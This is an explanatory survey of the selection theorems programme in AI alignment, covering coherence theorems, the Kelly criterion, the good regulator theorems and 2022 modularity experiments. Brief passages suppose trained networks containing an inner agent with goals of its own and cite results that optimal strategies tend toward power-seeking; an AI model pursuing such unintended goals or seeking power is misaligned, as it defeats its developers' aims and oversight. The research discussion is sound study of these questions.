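# The selection theorems programme in AI alignment, 2021–2026: results, reappraisals and objections

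## Before September 2021: what a selection theorem is and which ones existed

A selection theorem is a mathematical result about what kind of agent a selection process will favour across a broad class of environments. An agent here is any system that takes in information and acts on it to pursue a goal, such as an animal, a trading firm or a robot. A selection process keeps some designs and discards others according to how well they score. In natural selection, the score is the number of surviving offspring. In a market, it is money, since traders who lose all of theirs stop trading. Training a neural network is also a selection process, because it repeatedly shifts the network's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, towards values that score better.

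The name comes from *Selection Theorems* (johnswentworth, 2021), in which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a programme of finding and improving such results. AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend for them. Developers choose a neural network's training data and how it is scored, but they do not write its internals. If mathematics could show what a network needs in order to score well, researchers would know something about its internals before inspecting them. Several results of roughly this kind already existed in 2021, scattered across economics, information theory and cybernetics.

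Wentworth wanted theorems about an agent's type signature, a term he borrowed from programming. A function's type signature is the kind of input it takes and the kind of output it returns. "Add 1" and "multiply by 2" have the same type signature because both take a number and return a number. An agent's type signature also covers what its parts are, what passes between them, and how the physical or computational system implements them. One part might be a world model, which represents how the agent's environment behaves.

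*Understanding Selection Theorems*, a beginner's guide from 2022, illustrates the idea with two mopping robots. Robot A represents the room only by its current camera image, so if someone holds a photograph of another room up to the lens, it starts behaving as though it were in that room. Robot B keeps a memory of its surroundings separate from the image, so it moves to get a better view. A developer who keeps scrapping whichever prototype cleans worse will end up with robots like B, even without ever asking for a memory.

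A theorem can constrain what an agent does without constraining how it is built. Two systems are behaviourally equivalent if they act alike in every situation considered, even if their internals differ. For example, one calculator might carry out long multiplication while another looks up answers in a stored table. They give the same answers to every problem in the table, but only the first can solve problems outside it. Because a conclusion about behaviour in one set of situations may be of little help in another, claims about internals are more useful to alignment researchers, though they are also much harder to prove.

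### Coherence theorems

A strategy is dominated if some other strategy matches it in every case and beats it in at least one. Suppose someone pays 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains tomorrow, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it stays dry. Whatever the weather, they have paid $1.20 for a dollar, so buying neither ticket would have been better. Under a coherence theorem, an agent that avoids dominated strategies behaves as if it maximised expected utility. That is, it acts as if it gave each outcome a probability and a number for how good it is, then picked the action with the highest probability-weighted average. Wentworth ties these utilities and probabilities to the agent's actual workings only through behavioural equivalence. A coherence theorem becomes a claim about selection only with the added premise that some process finds the better strategies and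 rewards them. The usual versions also assume a money-like resource and an agent without internal state, and these assumptions were central to a later dispute.

### The Kelly criterion

Selection is explicit in a result that John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956). Kelly considered a gambler who bets repeatedly and can reinvest the winnings. For example, the gambler might bet on the coin that Haghani and Dewey (2017) used in an experiment in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. The coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a winning bet pays even money.

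Let a bettor stake a fixed share *f* of current wealth on heads each round. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*, so after *W* wins and *L* losses a starting sum *V*₀ has become

*V* = *V*₀ (1 + *f*)^*W* (1 − *f*)^*L*

Over a long run the proportion of wins settles at 60%. The logarithm of wealth therefore grows, per round, by

*g*(*f*) = 0.6 ln(1 + *f*) + 0.4 ln(1 − *f*)

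This is largest where 0.6/(1 + *f*) = 0.4/(1 − *f*), which gives *f* = 0.2. Staking 20% yields 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020, or about 2% compound growth a round. Expected wealth, by contrast, grows by a factor of 1 + 0.2*f* each round, so it rises with the stake up to 100%.

| Share staked each round | Growth of expected wealth per round | Long-run growth of log wealth per round |
|---|---|---|
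| 10% | 2% | +0.015 |
| 20% | 4% | +0.020 |
| 40% | 8% | −0.002 |
| 100% | 20% | ruin at the first loss |

The two columns differ because a few very lucky histories dominate the average. After ten rounds, the bettor who stakes everything has a 0.6% chance of holding 1,024 times the starting sum and a 99.4% chance of holding nothing, which gives an expected wealth of about 6.2 times the starting sum. The 20% bettor's average is also well above the typical result. Haghani and Dewey calculated that this bettor, starting with $25 and playing 300 rounds, has an expected wealth of about $3.2 million but a median of about $10,500.

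Kelly proved that if many bettors each stake a different fixed share of their money, the one using the growth-maximising share will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of any other and stay ahead. Most of the group's money ends up with that bettor. This happens whatever the bettors want, and the reason, Kelly wrote, "has nothing to do with the value function" that the gambler attaches to money. The result predicts who will hold the wealth later on. It gives someone who will play only once, or who would happily risk ruin for a small chance of a fortune, no reason to stake 20%.

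The prediction also depends on how the score accumulates. Kelly showed this with a variant in which the gambler may bet one dollar a week but may not reinvest the winnings. Gains then add up instead of multiplying, so even with the same coin, selection favors a different agent, one who bets the whole dollar on the event with the highest expected return.

Real people often don't behave like the agents this process favours. Haghani and Dewey gave $25 each to 61 people, mostly finance and economics students and young professionals, told them the odds, and let them bet on the coin for half an hour. Eighteen players bet everything on a single flip at some point, and 28% of the group went bust. The $250 cap on payouts changes the best strategy somewhat, but going broke on a favourable coin is unwise under any cap.

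Kelly compared his gambler only with rivals who also bet in fixed proportions, and Leo Breiman gave a more rigorous proof in 1961. Economists had meanwhile been arguing more broadly that competition weeds out everyone who is not rational. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, reviewed how that argument had fared. In one of their own models, the traders' rules affect prices, and a trader who saves at least as much as anyone else and divides the investment according to the true probabilities ends up with all the wealth. That trader acts like a Kelly bettor. But a rational trader with other preferences can lose everything to traders whose rules no rational person would adopt. In another class of models, with markets for every contingency, survival depends on patience and accurate beliefs, not on attitudes to risk.

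Blume and Easley also recall a warning from the economist Armen Alchian in 1950. Selection works only on the behaviours that are present, so the fastest runner wins the race even if all the runners are loafing. A theorem about the best possible agent does not apply to a selection process in which that agent never appears. The same problem arises whenever someone applies a result about optimal agents to trained neural networks.

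The Kelly criterion is a claim about behaviour, namely that the winner bets as if maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. The winner might do this by calculating logarithms, or by following a rule of thumb it picked up by luck, such as "always bet a fifth of your wealth".

### The good regulator theorem

A result from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, seemed to show something about an agent's internal structure. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that successful control requires a model of the system being controlled. They concluded that anyone designing a controller should begin by modelling that system, and that the brain, so far as it regulates well, must learn by forming models of its environment.

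Their set-up has three variables: the state of the system, *S*, which varies at random; the regulator's action, *R*; and the outcome, *Z*, which *S* and *R* together determine. For a thermostat, *S* would be the disturbance from outside, *R* the heating or cooling, and *Z* the temperature of the room. Conant and Ashby counted regulation as successful when the entropy of *Z* is as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and is zero when the outcome is always the same.

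*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a 2024 explainer, illustrates the short proof with three equally likely system states. In two of them, the regulator's action always produces outcome *z*₁. In the third, the regulator tosses a coin between an action that produces *z*₁ and one that produces *z*₃. Outcome *z*₁ then has probability 5/6 and *z*₃ has 1/6, for an entropy of about 0.65 bits. If the regulator instead always takes the action that produces *z*₁, the entropy falls to zero. In general, whenever a regulator mixes actions that lead to different outcomes in the same state, shifting probability towards the likelier outcome lowers the entropy, so an optimal regulator never mixes outcomes within a state.

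An optimal regulator might still choose at random between two actions with the same outcome. Conant and Ashby excluded such regulators as needlessly complex. Each remaining regulator's action is a fixed function of the system's state, and they took such a function to be a model of the system.

In *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (February 2021) called the title and summary of Conant and Ashby's paper perhaps the most misleading he had ever seen on a mathematics paper. His main complaint was about the word "model". A regulator that copies its input to its output is a function of the system's state, so it counts as a model however complicated the system is. So does a regulator that does the same thing in every state, as the 2024 explainer adds, though nobody would ordinarily say that such a device models anything. Wentworth also objected that the proof gives the regulator the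 system's exact state, which leaves it nothing to infer. Inferring hidden things from partial evidence is most of what people mean by modelling.

Measuring success by low entropy is also odd, because a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350°F scores very well. Wentworth treated this as more a matter of taste than a flaw, but he switched to expected utility so that "good" would mean good by some standard.

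His first repair gives the regulator only an observation *X* that carries information about *S*. The posterior distribution P(*S* | *X*) is the probability of each system state given that observation. If two observations lead to the same posterior, the regulator faces the same decision problem in both cases. A regulator with no needless variation will therefore respond to both in the same way, so its action depends only on the posterior.

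That is an improvement, since the regulator's behaviour now tracks an inference. The regulator acts as if it computes the posterior and then decides, but it could be a lookup table. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, which later adapted this version back to entropy, stresses that all these results concern inputs and outputs and leave the internal structure open.

A more recent theorem shows most clearly how little "having a model" can mean. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) did without the assumption of simplicity. They proved that whenever an agent can keep itself and its environment within some set of acceptable states, an observer can consistently interpret the agent as having beliefs about the environment and updating them. This applies even to a doorstop, which is their own test case. A doorstop has a single internal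 state, so the belief the observer attributes to it never changes, and Virgo and colleagues accept that its model is trivial.

### The Gooder Regulator theorem

Wentworth's second repair goes the other way, adding assumptions until something inside the regulator has to carry the information. This is the result that he and others call the Gooder Regulator theorem. Information now arrives in two instalments, with a memory in between:

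- *S* is the state of the system, which the regulator never observes directly.
- *X* is the early observations, which carry information about *S*.
- *M* is whatever the regulator stores from *X*. Once *M* is in place, *X* is gone.
- *Y* is later information, which settles what task the regulator faces.
- *Z* is the outcome. It depends on *S*, on *Y* and on the regulator's action *R*, which in turn can depend only on *M* and *Y*.

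Wentworth proved that if a regulator does as well as possible while storing as little as possible, and *Y* is varied enough, then its memory *M* must correspond one-to-one with the posterior P(*S* | *X*).

For example, let *S* be whether it rains this evening. In the morning, the regulator makes one of four observations. In the afternoon, someone offers it a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, for either 50 or 80 cents. The price is unrelated to the weather. To maximize its expected profit, the regulator should buy whenever the probability of rain exceeds the price in dollars.

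| Morning observation (*X*) | Probability of rain | At 50 cents | At 80 cents | Memory (*M*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sky | 20% | decline | decline | a |
| Falling barometer | 70% | buy | decline | b |
| Swallows flying low | 70% | buy | decline | b |
| Storm on the radar | 90% | buy | buy | c |

A minimal memory merges the barometer and the swallows because they lead to the same decision at every price. It must keep the barometer and the storm separate because they lead to different decisions when the offer is 80 cents. The regulator does not know in the morning which of the two prices will be offered, so its memory has to work for both. There are three posteriors, so the minimal memory has three states.

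The general proof follows the same route. If two posteriors are equal, the decision problem is the same, so the best strategy, meaning the action for each possible *Y*, is also the same. (Wentworth assumes for simplicity that the best strategy is unique.) He also assumes a sufficiently rich set of tasks, meaning that unequal posteriors require different actions under at least one *Y*. Since the action can depend only on *M* and *Y*, unequal posteriors must lead to different values of *M*. Because storage is minimal, *M* holds only the information needed to distinguish them.

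*Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* closes with four conditions: optimal decisions, information that arrives in more than one chunk, a penalty for storing it, and later information that can pick among many tasks. The last two matter most. Without the storage penalty, the regulator could keep a complete copy of *X*, which is a raw record rather than a model, and work everything out in the afternoon. Without the variety of tasks, it could store much less. If the ticket always cost 50 cents, for example, the regulator would need only one bit, "buy" or "decline", and would not remember whether the chance of rain was 70% or 90%.

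The requirement for variety is stricter than it may sound. The memory has to separate a 70% chance from a 71% chance only if some possible price falls between 70 and 71 cents. With coarser tasks, the regulator needs only a coarser summary, which keeps only the distinctions that could affect a decision.

This comes closer to a claim about internals than anything in Conant and Ashby, but it has two limits. First, the causal diagram already assumes a separate memory between the early data and the decision. The theorem describes what that memory contains, and does not apply to an agent without one. Second, as Wentworth noted, the one-for-one match leaves the encoding open. In the example, the labels a, b and c could stand for 20%, 70% and 90%, or equally for "never buy", "buy only at 50 cents" and "always buy". Under the theorem's assumptions, a stored belief and a stored plan determine each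 other, so the theorem does not establish which one the memory holds. It therefore does not guarantee that someone who opens up an AI system will find a recognisable model of the world.

In the comments on the post, one reader argued that training would favour neural networks with a component that compresses the information in *X* and stores it until *Y* arrives. The more varied the training tasks, the more aspects of the world that component would have to track, until it amounted to an internal model of the network's environment. Wentworth thought the outline was basically correct, though each architecture would need careful work to decide which part plays which role. The argument also assumes, as the theorem does, that the regulator decides optimally and stores no more information than it needs, and training guarantees neither. Wentworth had no plans to turn the post into a paper. He said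 it had been a side project towards answering the harder question of when a regulator's model mirrors the structure of the system as well as reproducing the right outputs.

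## Autumn 2021: what the programme promised and the first replies

Wentworth launched the programme with three posts on LessWrong, an online forum, between 28 September and 1 October 2021. He argued for it in the first, sorted the existing results in the second and listed the theorems he hoped for in the third. In December he published a plan that set out the order of the work and gave odds of success.

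In his founding post, Wentworth wrote that the search for selection theorems had a lot of "surface area", so researchers could approach it from many angles without duplicating each other's work, and newcomers could start without reading the whole alignment literature. He also expected that good enough theorems "would get us most of the way to solving the hardest parts of alignment".

Wentworth suggested some ways for newcomers to start. They could try to turn an observation, such as that animals that stay fixed in one spot usually don't develop brains, into a theorem about agents in general. Or they could apply an existing theorem to a real system, see where it fails and repair it, which is how he had arrived at his own ideas about markets. He also wanted people to test theorems on real systems, and thought they would learn most when a theorem failed. He thought each early theorem would probably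 settle only one aspect of an agent's type signature. Eventually he expected the core ideas to merge into a few "Fundamental Theorems of Agency", perhaps even one, though he didn't think the programme's value depended on that.

In the comments, Linda Linsefors offered a result proved jointly with Caspar Oesterheld, Joar Skalse and James Bell. They had studied how learning algorithms designed for problems in which only the chosen action affects the reward behave when the probabilities of choosing each action affect it too. A penalty taker faces this kind of problem when the goalkeeper has studied the taker's habits. Wentworth replied that this was definitely a selection theorem. The result is a small piece of evidence that other people could prove such theorems, although the four had proved this one without the programme.

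### The theorems on the list

Wentworth presented the list, in *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (johnswentworth, 2021), as his current best guesses. These are the ones that matter most for later developments:

- Selected agents will reason in natural abstractions and have goals about them. A natural abstraction is a summary of part of the world, such as "tree", that many different minds would converge on using.
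- An agent's goals will take the form of a set of utility functions, not a single one.
- An agent will have separate internal modules for its goals, its world model and its search for good actions, at least if it is large and its environment is complex enough.
- Varied environments will produce modular systems, whose parts interact much within themselves and little with each other.
- Broad optima will tend to be modular. A broad optimum is a good solution whose performance survives small changes to its own parameters.

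The first item responds to a mismatch that Wentworth thought economists and AI researchers had overlooked. In the coherence theorems, a utility function covers only outcomes the agent can bet on, but people care about things they can't bet on directly. Someone may want a friend to be happy, but a bet on the friend's happiness has to pay out on something observable, such as the friend's answer to a question. Researchers often cite the coherence theorems and then define utilities over entire states of the world, which the theorems don't cover.

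Edouard Harris, a commenter, asked why this was a blind spot, suggesting that one could treat the agent as choosing between lotteries over states of the world. Wentworth answered that the probabilities in those lotteries would have to come from outside the theorem. He wanted the theorem itself to determine the agent's probabilities and utilities, because a modeller who is free to choose them can make anything count as maximising expected utility. He wanted to know in what sense the bacterium *E. coli* approximates such a maximiser and a rock doesn't.

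He explained his interest in the bacterium in May 2022, on episode 15 of the AI alignment podcast AXRP. *E. coli* keeps swimming while the sugar concentration around it rises. When the concentration falls, it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Biologists talk about the cell as though it had goals and kept a model of its surroundings, but their mathematical models of it contain only chemical dynamics. Nobody had a method for deriving the goals from the chemistry, and Wentworth saw the same gap in neural networks.

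Wentworth had one lead on the form that goals might take. *Some Existing Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, 2021) describes how maximising utility is equivalent to compressing information. If a code uses *c* − *u* bits to write down an outcome with utility *u*, for some constant *c*, then minimising the expected message length also maximises expected utility. The code can cover any variable in a model of the world, so the goal no longer has to be about bets. But he rated this a very weak selection theorem, and it doesn't explicitly involve an agent.

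The idea of goals as sets of utilities came from financial markets. Economists have long known that a market as a whole generally doesn't behave like one expected utility maximiser, although the coherence theorems seem to imply that an ideal market should, because nobody can reliably extract free money from it. On AXRP, Wentworth gave the example of a market whose traders together hold 100 shares each of Apple and Google, and later 150 of each. The rate at which they will then swap Apple for Google depends on who gained from the trades in between. Apple will be more expensive relative to Google if those trades enriched people who like Apple than if they enriched people who like Google. The total holdings are the same in both cases, so no single utility function over total holdings can account for both prices.

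The coherence theorems miss this because they assume an agent without internal state, whereas a market's internal state is the distribution of wealth among its traders. Wentworth's replacement was a committee of "subagents", each with its own utility function, which chooses options where no member can be made better off without making another worse off. He thought this also described human motives surprisingly well, but he had proved only the version without uncertainty. The version in which each member also has its own probabilities was a conjecture.

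Wentworth found the question of internal modules the most interesting on the list. If selected agents keep their goals in a separate part, researchers might be able to find that part and read it. He thought a general theory of modularity would make this possible, and he found some encouragement in biology. Researchers can swap the receptor circuits of bacteria to make the bacteria follow different chemicals, which would be hard if everything in the cell depended on everything else. In computer simulations, goals that changed in a modular way had also led to modular designs. Yet he knew of no general theorem that explained this, and by the time of the AXRP interview he doubted that anyone had the right definition of modularity. He agreed that a theorem based on the wrong definition would need strong assumptions to prove a weak result.

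Charlie Steiner, another commenter, also doubted the proposed explanation. Some genes control whole segments of an animal's body, so a small mutation can add a segment without wrecking the animal. Modularity might therefore be useful because it makes large changes possible. Wentworth's argument from broad optima relied on nearly the opposite claim, that modularity makes small changes harmless.

### Why optimality was not the target

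Most existing selection theorems concern optimal agents. Wentworth wrote in the October list that he expected the most important results to come instead from broad optima and from robust optima, meaning those whose performance survives small changes to the environment. Critics later objected that training doesn't select for optimal agents, a point he had already partly conceded.

His argument for breadth is that natural selection and the usual methods for training neural networks both move in small steps, so neither can reach an excellent design if everything near it is bad. The effect grows with the number of parameters, and modern neural networks have billions. Suppose that the region from which a search climbs to solution A is twice as wide, in every direction, as the region that leads to solution B. With one parameter, a search that starts at random is twice as likely to end at A. With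 100 parameters, it is 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times as likely, even if B scores somewhat better.

A selection process tests solutions only on samples of the environment. Because those samples vary randomly, selection should favour robust solutions, meaning those that work across all of them. For example, a trading rule that fits last month's prices perfectly may lose money this month, and continued trading at new prices will eliminate it from the market.

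One reader of Wentworth's December plan questioned whether this added anything to breadth. The reader pointed out that evolution and training have no foresight, so they can't prepare a design for a change that hasn't happened yet. Wentworth replied that only breadth would matter if the process optimised one fixed function, but that robustness came from selection over many different samples. His reply answers the question only for variation that appears in the samples. A system can be robust to everything it met in training and still fail in a situation unlike any of it, and many worries about advanced AI concern such situations.

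Wentworth also saw robustness as a reason to expect agents at all. He took the argument from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, an earlier work on how training might produce systems that do their own optimising. A robot that has to make ten left-or-right turns to get through a maze has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible routes. Finding the right one takes ten bits of optimisation, each of which halves the number of candidates. If the maze never changes, training can find the route and build it in. If the maze changes every time and the robot receives a map at the entrance, no fixed route will work, so the robot has to find the route itself after seeing the map.

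This informal argument leaves gaps. The robot might carry a table with the right route for each of the 1,024 mazes instead of searching. With 40 turns the table would need about a trillion entries, so storage limits would make this design less feasible, but there may be other designs between a table and a search. Wentworth thought his Gooder Regulator theorem captured part of the argument, since its regulator also has to postpone a decision until crucial information arrives. But that theorem relies on a somewhat artificial memory limit and doesn't include a selection process. He called a full formal version of the argument a very promising research direction.

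### The Plan

*The Plan* (Wentworth, December 2021) placed all this within a strategy for alignment. The first step was to clear up basic confusions about what agents are. The second was ambitious value learning, which means building an AI that correctly learns human values and optimises for them. Wentworth gave the strategy a better than 50% chance of working in time. His median estimate, which he described as a gut estimate, was 10 to 15 years until artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities.

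Within the first step, abstraction came before selection theorems. To find an agent or a goal inside a trained network, a researcher has to know how to carve the network into meaningful parts, and Wentworth thought a theory of abstraction would supply the method. He hoped to have efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022. After that he would turn to why trained and evolved systems are so modular, and he expected selection theorems to carry him most of the remaining way. (His later plans leaned further towards natural abstractions.)

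He also explained why he wanted proofs, or at least proof-like arguments. A curve fitted to measurements of modularity in many trained networks would probably work well until an engineer tried something unlike those networks. If researchers knew which conditions produce modularity, and why, they could check whether a new system meets them. One commenter objected that plenty of fields achieve this kind of understanding without formalisation. Wentworth replied that an argument must be precise enough for people to tell exactly when it applies, and have enough internal structure for them to adapt it to new cases.

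In *The Plan*, Wentworth expected research on agency and alignment to go from nobody knowing which questions to ask to having a roadmap and a set of tools in about five years, which would be around the end of 2026. At minimum, he expected to have a workable paradigm himself, whether or not others adopted it. One route was to build a reliable instrument for measuring abstractions. Another was to prove a few big selection theorems, such as one on modularity, and verify them empirically. His better-than-even odds were not based on these two routes alone, and he added in the comments that a large part of those odds came from other people's work.

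Scott Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), supported the research but thought its track record was longer than Wentworth acknowledged. Wentworth had attributed MIRI's slow progress to its questions, which he thought focused too much on designing an AGI and too little on agents in general. Garrabrant replied that MIRI had been pursuing much the same goal all along. He argued that MIRI's lack of progress should lower Wentworth's expectations for his own programme at least as much as if MIRI had worked on that exact programme for half as long. Garrabrant did not consider this a large correction, because MIRI had averaged only about four publicly visible researchers on the subject over the previous decade.

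### What the theorems would be good for

Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, asked in a comment on the founding post how selection theorems could get anyone most of the way to a solution. He could imagine them showing that AI systems are aligned by default. If the systems aren't, he couldn't see how a theorem would quickly lead to a fix.

Wentworth's answer was mainly about human values. Shah himself had written about the difficulty of inferring values from behaviour. Someone who makes a bad move at chess may be a poor player or may be letting a child win, and an observer can't tell which from the move alone. An AI that learns values by watching people therefore needs further assumptions about how values and behaviour connect. Wentworth thought selection theorems could provide them, because natural selection produced humans and a theorem about what it produces would apply to us.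 He called this the main bottleneck in outer alignment, the problem of specifying what an AI should aim at.

He also thought selection theorems could help with inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the aim its developers specified. Training might produce an agent inside the network with goals of its own. Researchers could use selection theorems to learn which training conditions make that likely and what internal structure such an agent would have, so that they would know what to search for.

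Both uses yield knowledge, either of what human values are or of whether a network contains an unwanted agent. Neither provides a way to give an AI the right values once they are known. The promise to go "most of the way" therefore depends on Wentworth's judgement that getting the knowledge is the hard part, and the exchange with Shah did not test that judgement.

In a draft newsletter summary, Shah also wrote that he did not expect a selection theorem to derive an existential catastrophe solely from the premise that an AI is intelligent. He had previously argued that coherence arguments similarly do not establish on their own that an AI will pursue goals. They need an extra assumption, such as the existence of a resource, like money, that the agent doesn't value for its own sake. He did think it plausible that theorems with realistic assumptions would improve predictions about AI systems.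 He was more excited about studying particular routes to AGI, but rated the programme above other kinds of alignment research he had seen proposed.

Wentworth did not dispute the limit, and he was more critical of the existing theorems than Shah was. He wrote that the coherence theorems fail to show that humans maximise expected utility, because they contain hidden assumptions that humans don't meet, such as the absence of internal state. The argument he was criticising, whose form he considered sound, is that evolution favours creatures that don't waste resources, that such creatures maximise expected utility, and that humans therefore do so. When Shah's revised summary applied the same reasoning to machine learning, Wentworth pointed out that trained agents often have internal state too, and Shah added that qualification.

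*Some Existing Selection Theorems* had suggested where the missing resource might come from. Alex Turner had proved that, under certain assumptions about the environment, the best strategies for most goals involve similar "power-seeking" actions. Something useful for almost any goal might serve as money in a world that has none. Wentworth offered this only as a possible path, and it would depend on Turner's assumptions.

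Under the founding post, Steiner objected to the idea of a type signature itself. It is sometimes convenient to model a person's beliefs as simply true or false, and sometimes as probabilities, and Steiner asked of switching between the two, "What's stopping me?" One engineer might want an AI to extract a ranking of actions from its model of a human, while another might want a utility function and the world model it refers to. Steiner thought people would choose between such models based on what they needed, and didn't see how a theorem about agents would settle that choice.

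Wentworth replied that the right type signature also depends on the system being modelled. If a forecast gives a 50% chance of 0 and a 50% chance of 100, a user who insists on a single best estimate with a margin of error will get the average, 50, which will never happen. Asking for a person's utility function could go wrong in the same way if people don't have one. Given the right type signature, both of Steiner's engineers could compute what they wanted, and the second would know where the utility function was only an approximation.

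Steiner then raised a problem that concerns AI systems more directly. A programmer can label some of a model's parameters "world model" and others "preferences", but if training rewards only accurate predictions, the trained parameters need not match the labels. Wentworth's view implies much the same, since he held that nobody can choose a system's type signature arbitrarily. As a remedy, Steiner wanted a training method that balances a model's complexity and its errors differently, whereas Wentworth wanted to find out which structure selection produces anyway.

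### From a theorem to a real system

In *Epistemic Strategies of Selection Theorems*, published on 18 October 2021, Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, asked what someone would have to establish, beyond a correct proof, before a selection theorem could support a claim about an actual AI system.

Researchers would first have to show that the selection in the theorem really takes place. If the theorem describes a mechanism, such as natural selection, the real process has to work as the theorem assumes. Other theorems give only a criterion, such as "nobody can drain this agent of money through a series of bets", and need a separate explanation of why anything would enforce it. Researchers may also write the desired conclusion into the criterion, which makes the theorem easy to prove but useless.

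The environment also has to match the one the theorem assumes. A coherence theorem applies only where an agent with inconsistent preferences would meet the bets that exploit them. Wentworth had spoken of results that hold in "some broad class of environments". Shimi pointed out that this breadth can be a drawback, because the agent may have to face all those situations for the selection to work. Assuming a wide range of tests makes a theorem easier to prove but harder to apply to a system that has met only a few of them.

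Shimi counted all the existing theorems as behavioural, including the Gooder Regulator theorem. Wentworth had described that theorem a few weeks earlier as showing that a system contains an explicit world model, but Shimi read it as showing only that the regulator must be able to remember the relevant information. A theorem about internal structure can at best cover most of the agents that selection produces, because selection might always reach some odd design that performs well without the expected structure. Critics could attack such a theorem by finding unstructured agents that selection reaches easily, or they could accept the proof and show that real training draws its agents from a different distribution than the one in the theorem.

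Even when all of this holds, someone has to translate the conclusion back into facts about the system. Shimi thought most applications of theorems to the real world go wrong at this step. He had no procedure to recommend for it, so he left it as an open problem.

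## 2022: the attempt to explain why selected systems are modular

Only one organised project took up Wentworth's list under the programme's own name. Callum McDougall, Lucius Bushnaq and a colleague who published as Avery started it at AI Safety Camp 2022, where newcomers to the field do research part-time, with Wentworth as their mentor. The project continued after the camp with funding from the Centre for Effective Altruism. The team wanted to know when selection produces modular systems, and hoped to produce a few theorems covering both organisms and neural networks.

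The team used an example to explain why anyone worried about AI should care where modules come from. If a fairly weak and harmless AI kept its goals in a separate module, its developers could find that module, freeze its parameters and let further training improve everything else. This requires that training never favours building new goals elsewhere in the network, and the team highly doubted that the scheme would work as it stood.

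Organisms are full of modules, such as the heart and the liver. Genetic algorithms imitate evolution on a computer by scoring a population of designs, keeping the best and making randomly altered copies of them. Yet when the designs are neural networks, the result usually has everything connected to everything. Selection alone therefore does not seem to be enough to produce modules.

### Two explanations from biology

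The leading explanation was that the environment changes in modular ways. For example, temperature and terrain can vary independently, so an animal that regulates heat with one system and moves with another can adapt to a change in either without altering both systems.

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon reported producing this effect in simulation in 2005. In one experiment, small neural networks had to recognise patterns in the left and right halves of a "retina" four pixels wide and two high. Networks that evolved with the fixed goal "a left pattern and a right pattern" were not modular. When Kashtan and Alon switched between this goal and "a left pattern or a right pattern" every few rounds of selection, the networks evolved one module for each half of the retina and a small final part that combined the two signals. Only the final part had to change when the goal switched. Kashtan and Alon reported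 a similar result for evolved logic circuits.

In *The Evolutionary Origins of Modularity* (2013), Jeff Clune and colleagues offered a different explanation. They used almost the same retina task, with two blocks of 2 × 2 pixels, but kept the goal fixed. They selected some networks for performance alone and penalized others for each connection as well. Only the penalized networks became modular. After a limited number of generations, they also generally performed better, although the best single network came from the unpenalized group. When the researchers switched the goal once, from "and" to "or", the modular networks adapted faster. Clune and colleagues concluded that modularity first evolves because connections are penalized, and then helps networks adapt. Varying the goal as well made the networks even more modular, so the two explanations are compatible.

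The camp team wasn't convinced that connection costs could be the main cause of modularity in nature. Connections in a brain use a lot of resources, but it is less obvious that signalling molecules do in bacteria, which are also modular. The team found it more plausible that distance matters, because cells mostly exchange signals with their neighbours.

### How to measure modularity

Biologists usually score modularity with a quantity called *Q*. It treats the system as a network of nodes and connections, divides the nodes into groups, and asks how many more connections fall inside the groups than chance would put there:

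*Q* = (1/2*m*) Σ (*A*ᵥᵥᵥ − *k*ᵥ*k*ᵥᵥ / 2*m*)

Here *m* is the total number of connections, *A*ᵥᵥᵥ is 1 if nodes *v* and *w* are connected and 0 if not, *k*ᵥ and *k*ᵥᵥ are the numbers of connections *v* and *w* have, and the sum runs over pairs in the same group. A program tries many groupings of the nodes and keeps the highest score.

In a network of two triangles joined by one connection, six of the seven connections lie inside the triangles. If the connections were random, half would lie there on average, so *Q* = 6/7 − 1/2 ≈ 0.36. If all six nodes are connected to each other, no grouping scores above zero.

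Measuring a neural network's modularity requires deciding how strong each connection is, and the team found no way of doing this that they could justify at a deep level. If two neurons always carry the same value and feed a third with weights of +1 and −1, their signals cancel, but a measure based on the size of the weights records two strong connections. On the networks the team looked at, a measure based on weights and one based on derivatives could give different answers about whether there was any significant modularity. Daniel Filian, who had co-written some of the papers that found modules in modern networks, told the team that the finding disappeared when his group repeated the work with a different measure.

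The team thought a better measure would track information. The obvious candidate was mutual information, which is how much the state of one part reveals about another. But two parts that never communicate still share a great deal of information if each retains enough to reconstruct the same input. The team therefore turned to causal versions, which measure what would happen in one part if someone changed the other. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) also called defining and quantifying modularity an open problem in *Clustering units in neural networks*.

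### What the team ran

The team tried to reproduce the retina experiment with networks of fewer than twenty nodes, but mostly failed. Networks that evolved under alternating goals were no more modular than those that evolved under a fixed goal. This remained true when the team changed the mutation rate, the population size and the rule for choosing parents.

The team chose parents by a simpler rule than Kashtan and Alon had used in their 2005 experiment, and left out the logic circuits. They argued that an effect as general as the one Kashtan and Alon proposed shouldn't depend on such details. That seems fair, but it means the result counts against a general law without proving the original finding wrong.

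The failure revealed a gap in the team's theory. They had reasoned that if a module holds a tenth of a network's parameters, and a new goal requires changes only in that module, then the search for a new solution has only a tenth as many dimensions to explore. But a non-modular network might need even fewer changes to switch from "and" to "or". Such networks may be rare, but selection that repeatedly switches between the same two goals will favour them. A modular network would cope better with unfamiliar changes, though the experiment didn't test this. The team also couldn't rule out that their algorithm was unable to find modular solutions at all.

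To tell these apart, they proposed drawing the goals at random from a large set that shared the same subtasks, so that no goal came up twice. A network might receive images of two handwritten digits, *M*₁ and *M*₂, and have to output *a* × *M*₁ + *b* × *M*₂. The experimenter would change *a* and *b* from time to time and reveal them only through the network's errors. Recognising digits would remain useful as the arithmetic changed.

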